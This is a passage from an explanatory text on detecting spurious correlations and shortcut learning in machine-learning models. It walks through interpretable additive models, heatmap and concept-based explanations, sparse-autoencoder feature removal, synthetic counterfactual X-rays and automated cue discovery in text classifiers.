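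The correlation is therefore spurious relative to a particular use. It would also stop holding if doctors acted on it. If they sent asthma patients home because a model rated them as low-risk, those patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low. Using the model would cause this distribution shift, so a test on past records could not reveal it, no matter how many hospitals supplied them.

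Assigning patients at random to hospital or home would give the right data, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical, since some severely ill patients would be sent home. They suggested giving randomly chosen doctors access to the model and comparing how their patients fared with how other doctors' patients did. They also planned to train new models on data that included patients treated at home.

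### What the curves guarantee

The graphs of an additive model show its whole calculation. If asthma is not part of any pair, the scores of two patients who differ only in whether they have asthma will always differ by the same number of points, whatever their other findings. This follows from the formula and needs no assumption about the data. But it guarantees only that readers can see what the model computes, and they still have to recognise any fault themselves.

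Readers notice patterns that contradict what they already know. The asthma rule was easy to spot because any doctor would find it odd. The 1990s researchers did not recognise the similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, even though some of their models were readable. A false pattern that looks sensible could escape notice, and people can often find a reason for a surprising one. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that the age curve's jump at about 67 might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, though they add that such details might instead come from overfitting or other variables.

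Some faults do not appear in the graphs. The database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor deciding on admission has only the findings up to that moment. A blood-pressure curve does not show when the blood pressure was measured, so a reader would have to consult the database's documentation to discover this mismatch.

Correlated features are a further difficulty because an effect removed from one term can return through another. The 46 findings include ten diseases, one of them asthma, and a count of how many of the ten the patient has. Asthma therefore equals the count minus the other nine. If a developer deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, the new model could reproduce the whole effect by subtracting 0.3 points for each disease in the count and adding 0.3 for each of the other nine that the patient had. Editing the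 finished model avoids retraining, but the original training may already have split the asthma effect among several terms, and deleting one would then remove only part of it. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the graphs of the remaining correlated features.

A model's size also limits how much of it a person can check. The readmission model used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms, so spending one minute on each term would take about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much they contributed to an individual patient's score and examined the top six for each of three patients. This helps explain individual predictions, but it could easily miss a faulty term that affects only a few patients.

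The method also needs features that mean something to the reader. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, and a doctor can learn nothing from a curve for the redness of one pixel, since a lesion can appear anywhere in the picture. In text, a curve for the word "asthma" would be readable but would give the same points to "has asthma" and "no history of asthma". For such data, developers usually train an opaque network and then try to explain it, for example with heatmaps that mark the parts of an input credited with the output.

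### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two features or all eight. The researchers chose the apartments and rounded the predictions so that all participants almost always saw the same ones, which meant that differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

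The two-feature model estimated an apartment's price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. This worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments, where extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gave about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the two surplus bathrooms. The researchers wanted to see who would correct this overestimate.

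In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. But participants who saw a formula corrected the overestimate less than those who saw no formula (p = 0.003, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in 1,000). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

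In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. This suggested that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, seeing the formula made no significant difference. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people less likely to correct the mistake.

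These results are strong evidence against assuming that transparency helps everyone who uses a model. They are weaker evidence about medicine, because the participants were laypeople working on one task with one type of model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that experts might behave differently.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should design readable models from the start, because explaining opaque ones afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. She writes that readable models could replace opaque ones in several fields, including computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they cannot know whether it would have been less accurate.

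The apartment experiments are weaker evidence against this case than they may seem, because they tested people making one decision at a time with the formula on the screen. In the pneumonia project, specialists looked for faults before any doctor used the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly read their formula when designing their test, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and invented an apartment that would expose the error. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model.

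For users of a finished model, they suggest automatic warnings about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone requests it. In a hospital, a specialist could review every curve before the model is released, and the treating doctor could see a warning when a patient's findings are unlike those in the training data.

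## Heatmaps and other explanations: the horse photographs and a blinded study

When an image model is too complex to read, its developers often use heatmaps to explain its outputs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heatmaps to discover that a classifier was recognising many horses by a copyright tag on the photograph.

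### The tag on the horse photographs

The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type of image model that summarises the patterns in small patches of a picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and compared it with a deep neural network. Both models recognised horses in the test photographs with high accuracy, but the network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's marked the lower left corner, where a tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. It had previously gone unnoticed, as people rarely look through thousands of photographs one by one.

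The researchers then altered some photographs to check what the heatmaps suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's output for "horse" but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model classified it as "horse" instead of "car".

Researchers have since used explanations to look for cues in many other models, including ones that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

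### From the output back to the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output score among the pixels of the input. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

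Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and the sum over k covers all the neurons that feed into j. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2. Those inputs receive relevances of 2 and 1. Since each neuron passes on exactly as much as it received, the relevances of all the pixels p add up to the model's score for the image x:

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

This equation guarantees that a heatmap accounts for the whole score, but not that it divides the score correctly among the pixels. A heatmap that credited everything to one arbitrary pixel would also satisfy it. The best evidence that the classifier relied on the tag therefore comes from cutting and pasting the tag, which measured its effect directly, while the heatmap only suggested what to cut.

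### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Inspecting heatmaps individually is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups them automatically:

1. The analyst computes a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse photographs.
2. The analyst shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. A clustering algorithm groups heatmaps that have similar patterns.
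4. The analyst examines the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the algorithm computes from the similarities between heatmaps. A large gap between one eigenvalue and the next suggests that the groups are well separated.
5. A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the model is using a valid feature.

For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The heatmaps marked a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding scenery in another, and the tag in the remaining two. One of the tag groups contained upright photographs and the other wide ones, probably because converting the heatmaps to the same shape put the tag in a different place in each group.

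SpRAy also found that the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses, used a spurious cue to recognise aeroplanes. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to associate it with them. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this cue when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, which is good evidence that clustering can reveal things that people overlook.

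But SpRAy groups heatmaps mainly by where the relevance falls. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that accidental cues often appear in different places in different images, and sometimes in only a few images. Such a cue might never form a recognisable group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to supply group labels for retraining and found that it struggled with complex features and very small groups.

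### Wolves and snow

In another well-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) used a method called LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME divides an image into regions, replaces some of them with their average colour, and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on snow to identify wolves.

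The researchers had arranged this result in advance. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) explain in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning* that the training photographs showed wolves with snow and huskies without it. The classifier then misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The demonstration shows that an explanation can display a cue its users already know about. It is weaker evidence that they would have found the snow if they had not been looking for it.

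A poor explanation can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments, one using husky photographs, in which participants tried to predict a classifier's decisions. Participants who saw a map that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image, but was unrelated to the classifier, did worse than those who saw no explanation.

### Planting cues in X-rays and dog photographs

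By 2022, many studies had used explanations to reveal spurious cues, but several experiments had found that people struggled to detect faulty models even when given explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues suspected that the results depended on whether the user already knew about the cue. They trained models to rely on planted cues so that they would know what a correct explanation should show.

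The study used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, the researchers added a cue to the training images of one class: a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty class.

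To check that a model had learned to rely on a cue, they added the cue to images that had previously received another answer. If c is the class that the cue accompanied in training, then

spurious score = P(model answers c once the cue is added | model did not answer c before)

If pasting the tag onto 100 such X-rays changes the model's answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

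They then tested three types of explanation:

- Heatmaps, which they computed with four methods. The gradient method measures how much the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.
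- Concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Training-image ranking, which estimates how much each training image influenced the model's performance on a given test image.

### Three measures of an explanation

Adebayo and colleagues scored the explanations with three measures. For heatmaps, S is a standard index of visual similarity between two images. A score of 0.2 to 0.4 indicates weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 strong.

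known-cue detection = S(reliant model's map with the cue, ideal map marking only the cue)

cause for concern = S(reliant model's map without the cue, normal model's map without the cue)

false alarm = S(normal model's map with the cue, reliant model's map with the cue)

A good method would score high on known-cue detection and low on the other two. Despite its name, a high cause-for-concern score means that a faulty model's heatmaps look normal. For the hand X-rays, the results were:

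| Heatmap method | Cue | Known-cue detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tag | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | Tag | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | Tag | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | Tag | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gradient | Blur | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | Blur | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | Blur | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
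| Guided backpropagation | Blur | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

When the tag was present, all four methods marked it reasonably well in models that relied on it. None marked the blur well. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best but also had the highest cause-for-concern and false-alarm scores. Earlier studies had found that methods of this kind produce much the same map whatever the network's later layers have learned, which may explain both results.

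The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the methods scored below 0.4, so the reliant and normal models' maps differed even on X-rays without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps did not reveal the cue. A developer normally has no normal model for comparison, and an unusual map of an X-ray without a tag does not identify a tag as the cue.

The false alarms could be severe. For the dog photographs, the researchers also compared each model's maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. Gradient maps from normal models scored 0.76, while those from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71. A user who judged models by how clearly their heatmaps marked the tag could therefore have rejected a normal model in favor of one that relied on the tag.

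The other types of explanation also depended on the user knowing about the cue. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but did not detect the blur. When they tested only medically meaningful concepts, such as particular bones of the hand, they found no significant difference between models that relied on the cue and normal models. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

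Training-image ranking worked when the researchers started from a test image that contained the cue, because the highest-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. But those images also tended to belong to the correct class, which is usually a sign of a good model, so the ranking could have given false confidence to a user who did not know about the cue.

### The study with 200 participants

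Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the subject. Some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on accidental cues, and the others, the blinded group, did not. They saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept activation scores, a training-image ranking or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

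| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told of cues | Reliant model, blinded | Reliant model, told of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blinded participants did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they saw. Participants who knew about possible cues rejected the models only when they saw concept activation scores. This may be because a list of concepts can include the tag by name, whereas someone looking at a heatmap has to recognise the tag and decide that it matters.

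Explanations may still have made people somewhat more cautious. The median rating for a reliant model was 3 with heatmaps and 4 with no explanation, though medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure. The study is good evidence that explanations alone do not enable ordinary users to inspect models reliably. Many of the participants were not specialists, so it does not show how well a radiologist would do with X-rays.

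### Why heatmaps miss an unknown cue

A heatmap can mark only what is in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a model that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had added to training photographs. The model misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, could not show the reason, because the patch was absent from that photograph. The researchers then identified the training image that had most influenced the prediction and the pixels in it that mattered most, which showed the patch.

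A heatmap also shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that area the model uses. If the model relies on background blur, even an accurate map would mark only the background. A user might conclude that the model was responding to grass or furniture, and would have no reason to suspect the blur. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most heatmap studies inspect images one at a time and assume that people can see the cue.

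A heatmap may also raise a false alarm by marking a tag that the model does not use, so a suspicious mark is not proof of a fault. Users who investigate every suspicious mark may put much of their effort into harmless ones, but if they ignore the marks, they may miss a spurious cue that the model does use.

### Confirming a suspicion

Adebayo and colleagues do not conclude that explanations are useless. They recommend them for confirming that a model relies on a visible cue, provided that the user already suspects it and meets these conditions:

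- For a heatmap, the image must contain the suspected cue, and the map must explain the score for the class that the cue accompanies. To investigate the hospital tag, a user would explain the "pre-puberty" score of an X-ray with the tag.
- For concept activation, the user must define the cue as a concept and test it against that class.
- For training-image ranking, the test image must contain the cue.

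Lapuschkin and colleagues did find the tag in the horse photographs without suspecting it beforehand, but the circumstances were favourable. The tag was visible and appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs, so ten chosen at random would include at least one tag 89% of the time. If only 1% had the tag, the chance would be about 10%. The researchers also had a second model whose heatmaps looked quite different, which gave them a reason to look more closely.

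A user who suspects a particular cue may not need a heatmap. Before computing any explanations, Adebayo and colleagues used the spurious score to establish which models were faulty, by adding the cue and counting the answers that changed. This test is more direct and avoids the false alarms. Explanations are more useful for suggesting cues to test, or when the cue is hard to add or remove without changing other parts of the image.

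### Searching for patterns across many explanations

More recent methods, like SpRAy, look for patterns across a whole dataset. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare heatmaps from three models. One is the model under audit, another predicts an attribute that might be a cue, such as a patient's sex, and the third performs the original task but learns from data in which that attribute is approximately balanced. For each image, they divide the heatmaps into a grid and rank the squares by how much credit they receive. If u, v and w are the rankings from the audited, attribute and balanced models, the score for reliance on the attribute is

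ρ = corr(u with w's influence removed, v with w's influence removed)

A high score means the audited model and the attribute model emphasise the same parts of the image to a degree that the balanced model does not explain. The method then groups images with similar patterns. Achara and colleagues tested it on five datasets, including ISIC 2019, and used the groups to find sets of images that accounted for a large share of a model's errors.

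This makes the comparison quantitative, and it can separate cues that occur in different parts of different images. But the user must have recorded the attribute, so a cue that nobody thought to record is still as hard to find as it was in the data audits of skin photographs.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, look for shortcuts without needing a recorded attribute. They extract the segments of sound that best explain a classifier's decisions, describe them with several audio-language models, and use a language model to find concepts that recur in the descriptions. A person then reviews a list of words, such as the names of background noises, rather than a large number of recordings. They evaluated the method on sound datasets with and without planted correlations. It can help only with cues that the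 captioning models can detect and describe.

### Asking a network about a chosen concept

Heatmaps assign credit to parts of the input. Other methods look for recognisable features inside the network. Concept activation vectors are an early example, and Adebayo and colleagues tested them with a procedure called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To test whether a model relies on a hospital tag, the user takes these steps:

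1. The user collects images that contain the tag and others that do not.
2. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for each image.
3. The user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form the concept vector v, which points in the direction that represents the tag.
4. For an image from the class in question, the user calculates how much the class's score would change if the activations h moved slightly in that direction:

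sensitivity = ∇ₕ score(h) · v

A positive value means that more of the concept would raise the score. Adebayo and colleagues repeated the linear training 100 times and applied significance tests, because a single run can produce a misleading direction by chance. For the hand bones, they used images in which a radiologist had marked the relevant regions.

The user has to choose the concepts. A method called ACE is designed to avoid this by cutting images into segments and treating recurring segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation algorithms on images with planted cues, the algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

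### Removing features from a biography classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduces SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method that lists a model's influential features before anyone names a cue. Marks, Rager and colleagues tested it on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. As with cows that are always on grass, the labels could not show which feature the classifier should use. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

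The classifier used the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT has five steps:

1. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large list. If x is the vector of activations, then x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture.
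2. They estimate how the classifier's error m would change without each feature: effect = m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x). They approximate this from gradients, because calculating it exactly for every feature would take too long.
3. A person reads the text passages that most strongly activate each influential feature, and decides whether it is relevant to the profession.
4. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero.
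5. They may then retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, without those features.

The autoencoder is necessary because individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

The researchers found 67 influential features and judged 55 to be irrelevant, including ones that promoted language associated with women. Removing these raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%, about the same as the 93.0% reached by a classifier trained on balanced data. The original classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. This fell to 54.0% after the removal and 52.0% after retraining, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining could have brought back the effect of gender if the remaining features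 had carried enough information about it, but it did not.

Marks and colleagues also used the gender labels in the balanced data to choose 55 features to remove. This gave the same overall accuracy as when a person chose the features without those labels, but a lower worst-group accuracy, 62.9% compared with 76.0%.

### Repeating the experiment on larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested SHIFT on two larger language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters compared with Pythia's 70 million. They compared it with concept bottleneck probing, which forces the prediction to go through a set of chosen concepts, and with linear probing, which uses a small number of autoencoder features. They report these worst-group accuracies:

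| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased biographies | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Linear probing | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

The SHIFT figures for Pythia are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, so the Gemma results are the main new evidence. On these models, removing features was not enough without retraining. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) offers a way to express this. It automates SHIFT to measure the quality of autoencoders, and calculates how much of the possible improvement the removal achieves:

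score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

This calculation gives scores of 0.86 for Pythia but only 0.13 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 for Gemma-2-9B, using the overall accuracies that Yin and colleagues report. With retraining, all three scores are above 0.95.

SHIFT's lead over simpler methods also shrinks on larger models. On Pythia, SHIFT with retraining beat both alternatives by about 20 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B it led by about five points, and on Gemma-2-9B both alternatives did slightly better. SHIFT may still be easier to inspect, but these results give little reason to expect it to be much more accurate on bigger models.

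Yin and colleagues also propose a faster way to select the features, using a regression that favours a small number of predictors. For Gemma-2-2B it took 47 seconds, compared with 371 for SHIFT, and led to similar accuracy after retraining. Neither figure includes the time a person spends interpreting the features.

### How far the method depends on the person judging

SHIFT does not require its user to know the cue in advance, but the people who judged the features in the original experiment had also designed the experiment and knew that gender was the cue. The experiment therefore does not show how often a person would recognise an unexpected cue. Participants in a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) were given similar help. In the task description, they were told that the models suffer from spurious correlations, given wolves and snow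 as an example, and asked to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant.

A cue can also escape the person's review if the autoencoders fail to capture it. In Pythia, they missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such parts of the model remain uninterpretable. Their method also needs autoencoders for the model in question, which take a lot of computing power to train.

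When a feature is only partly relevant, there may be no good choice between keeping and disabling it. *FIND* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which crowd workers judged the features of text classifiers and the researchers disabled those that seemed irrelevant. On two datasets of abusive language, this disabled 12 of 30 features on average and unexpectedly increased gender bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and related to one gender, so they looked relevant to the task. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender words, even if it also detected abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features on average and reduced the bias on both datasets, except on one measure that stayed about the same.

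## Altering or withholding part of the input: synthetic X-rays and questions without their image

SHIFT and concept activation vectors both require access to a model's internal activations. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still look for accidental cues by changing a single feature of an input and checking whether the output changes. The tester can also withhold something the task should require, such as the image a question asks about, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

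A counterfactual input is a copy of an input with only one feature changed. The photograph of a Ferrari with a copyright tag pasted onto it was a simple example. Many cues are harder to add. To find out whether a pneumonia model also responds to an enlarged heart, a tester would need an X-ray of the same patient with a bigger heart and everything else unchanged.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

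*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes synthetic chest X-rays by editing real ones. The user supplies an X-ray and a short prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and the tool returns the X-ray with that disease added. RoentMod combines two existing programs: RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, and a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that modifies existing pictures. It adds random noise to the X-ray and then removes the noise in steps, steering each step towards the prompt. Adding more noise allows the tool to change more of the picture.

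The researchers used the tool to test models that look for many diseases. Very ill patients often have several diseases, so such a model might learn to raise its score for every disease when it detects any one of them. For example, fluid around the lungs would raise the score for pneumonia, and a patient who had only the fluid might be falsely diagnosed with pneumonia.

Cooke and colleagues first checked the edits. They added eight diseases, one at a time, to 100 X-rays with no recorded disease, and a radiologist and a radiology resident read the 800 edited images without seeing the prompts. The readers considered 93% realistic. For six of the diseases, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images. They found emphysema in only 76% and lung nodules in only 70% of the images meant to show them, so the researchers left these two diseases out of the later tests.

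The readers also found diseases that were not in the prompt. When the prompt specified fluid in the lungs (oedema), 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart. This is medically plausible, because poor heart function usually causes oedema. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases, so many of the edits changed two things at once.

### Higher scores for diseases that nobody added

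The researchers then tested four publicly available models. They compared each model's scores for a normal X-ray with its scores for six edited copies, each with one disease added. Because the models' scores are not directly comparable, they converted every score to a percentile, its rank among the same model's scores for a whole collection of X-rays:

change = percentile for the edited X-ray − percentile for the original

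With every model, adding one disease changed the scores for all the others, usually upwards. In one model, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. The scores from another, Ark+, changed least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised them by 20 to 58 points for every disease. Heatmaps for a third model marked the added disease even when the score was for a disease that would appear elsewhere in the chest.

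Some of these increases may be correct. If an edit also enlarged the heart, a good model should raise its score for an enlarged heart. Cooke and colleagues excluded images in which readers saw an unrequested disease outside the original eight, but kept those in which the unrequested disease was one of the eight. The change in the hernia score after adding oedema is harder to explain this way, because hernia was not among the diseases that often appeared unrequested.

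The editing may also leave traces that people cannot see, as cameras do, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this. ElixrB and Ark+ both tended to report oedema whichever disease the researchers had added. A trace shared by the edited images might cause this, although readers did see oedema in some images where the researchers had not requested it. A tester could measure the effect of editing by running normal X-rays through the editing tool with a prompt for a normal chest. If the scores still rose, the editing would be at least partly responsible.

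The researchers also trained a new model on real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with an existing model trained only on real NIH X-rays. On other NIH X-rays, the new model had a higher AUC for all six diseases. For oedema, its AUC was 0.901, compared with 0.766 for the existing model. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, its AUC was higher for five diseases, by 0.011 to 0.114, and slightly lower for lung masses. The two models came from different projects, so the synthetic images may not account for the whole difference.

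Retraining greatly reduced the model's response to unrelated diseases, but the synthetic X-rays introduced a new spurious correlation in the opposite direction. Every synthetic X-ray of a sick patient was made with exactly one requested disease, so the new model tended to score a disease too low when another was present.

### Proposing and removing cues in text

RoentMod's user has to decide which disease to add. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this choice for text classifiers. Their main example is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has six steps:

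1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might serve as cues. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. A second language model checks the code, and the program merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. A statistical test selects patterns associated with a label, and the researchers repeat the test on examples they had set aside.
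4. The researchers look at real examples in which a pattern points to the wrong label. They keep the pattern if the classifier chooses that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and the second language model checks that the answer is still the same.
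6. The researchers compare the classifier's outputs for the original example x and the edited example x′, where y is the label associated with the pattern:

effect = average of [P(y | x′) − P(y | x)]

If the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the p-value is below 0.01, they conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern.

For MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten remained after the statistical test. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor, relied on six. These are four of the ten:

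| Pattern | Associated label | Average effect for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | −15.0 points | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | −11.1 points | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradicts | −7.9 points | Both |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | −7.4 points | Neither |

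The last pattern had the strongest statistical link with its label of all ten. Ravuru and Srivastava use it to illustrate that a classifier does not necessarily rely on a strong association in the data. The principle is sound, but this example is weak evidence for it. The effect for BERT was about as large as for negation, but negation passed the test with 421 edited examples, and this pattern had only 27. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test with so few examples had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

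Some edits seem to have changed the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 100 edited examples and found that the original answer still held in 94, including 45 of the 50 sentence pairs. In the other five pairs the meaning had shifted slightly, for example from "never" to "rarely", so that "neither" became a better answer. If such shifts lowered the probability of the old label from nearly 1 to nearly 0 in 10% of pairs, the average would fall by about ten points, as much as many of the measured effects. The actual influence was probably much smaller, because the shifts were slight. BERT and RoBERTa also received the same edited pairs, but for three patterns only BERT's answers changed significantly. Faulty edits alone would not easily explain that difference.

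The edits often remove several patterns at once. In one pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o deleted "all" from the premise and replaced "neither" and "no one" in the hypothesis, which eliminated four of the ten patterns. The effect is measured for the whole edit, so it doesn't isolate each pattern's contribution.

UNMASK also doesn't determine whether a cue is legitimate. In a collection of online comments, it found ten patterns that classifiers used to identify toxic comments. Six involved words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, and Ravuru and Srivastava found these six without demographic labels. But the pattern with the largest effect involved insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good evidence that a comment is toxic. A person still has to decide which of the ten patterns a classifier should ignore.

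Automation makes the search much wider at little cost. One complete run on the sentence pairs cost less than $10 in language-model fees. But the search can only find cues that a line of code can express, so a classifier that relied on a comment's topic or style could pass without any of its cues being found.

### Judging a sentence pair from one sentence

Researchers had found some of the same patterns years earlier by withholding the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It did much better than always choosing the most common label, which would be right 34% of the time on SNLI, one of the collections they studied. It should have done no better, because whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on both sentences.

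The hypotheses contained cues because of how people had written them. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote sentences that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. They often added a negation to write a contradiction, removed a detail such as someone's gender to write a sentence that followed, and added a purpose to write a neutral one. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis added that she did this to help provide for her family.

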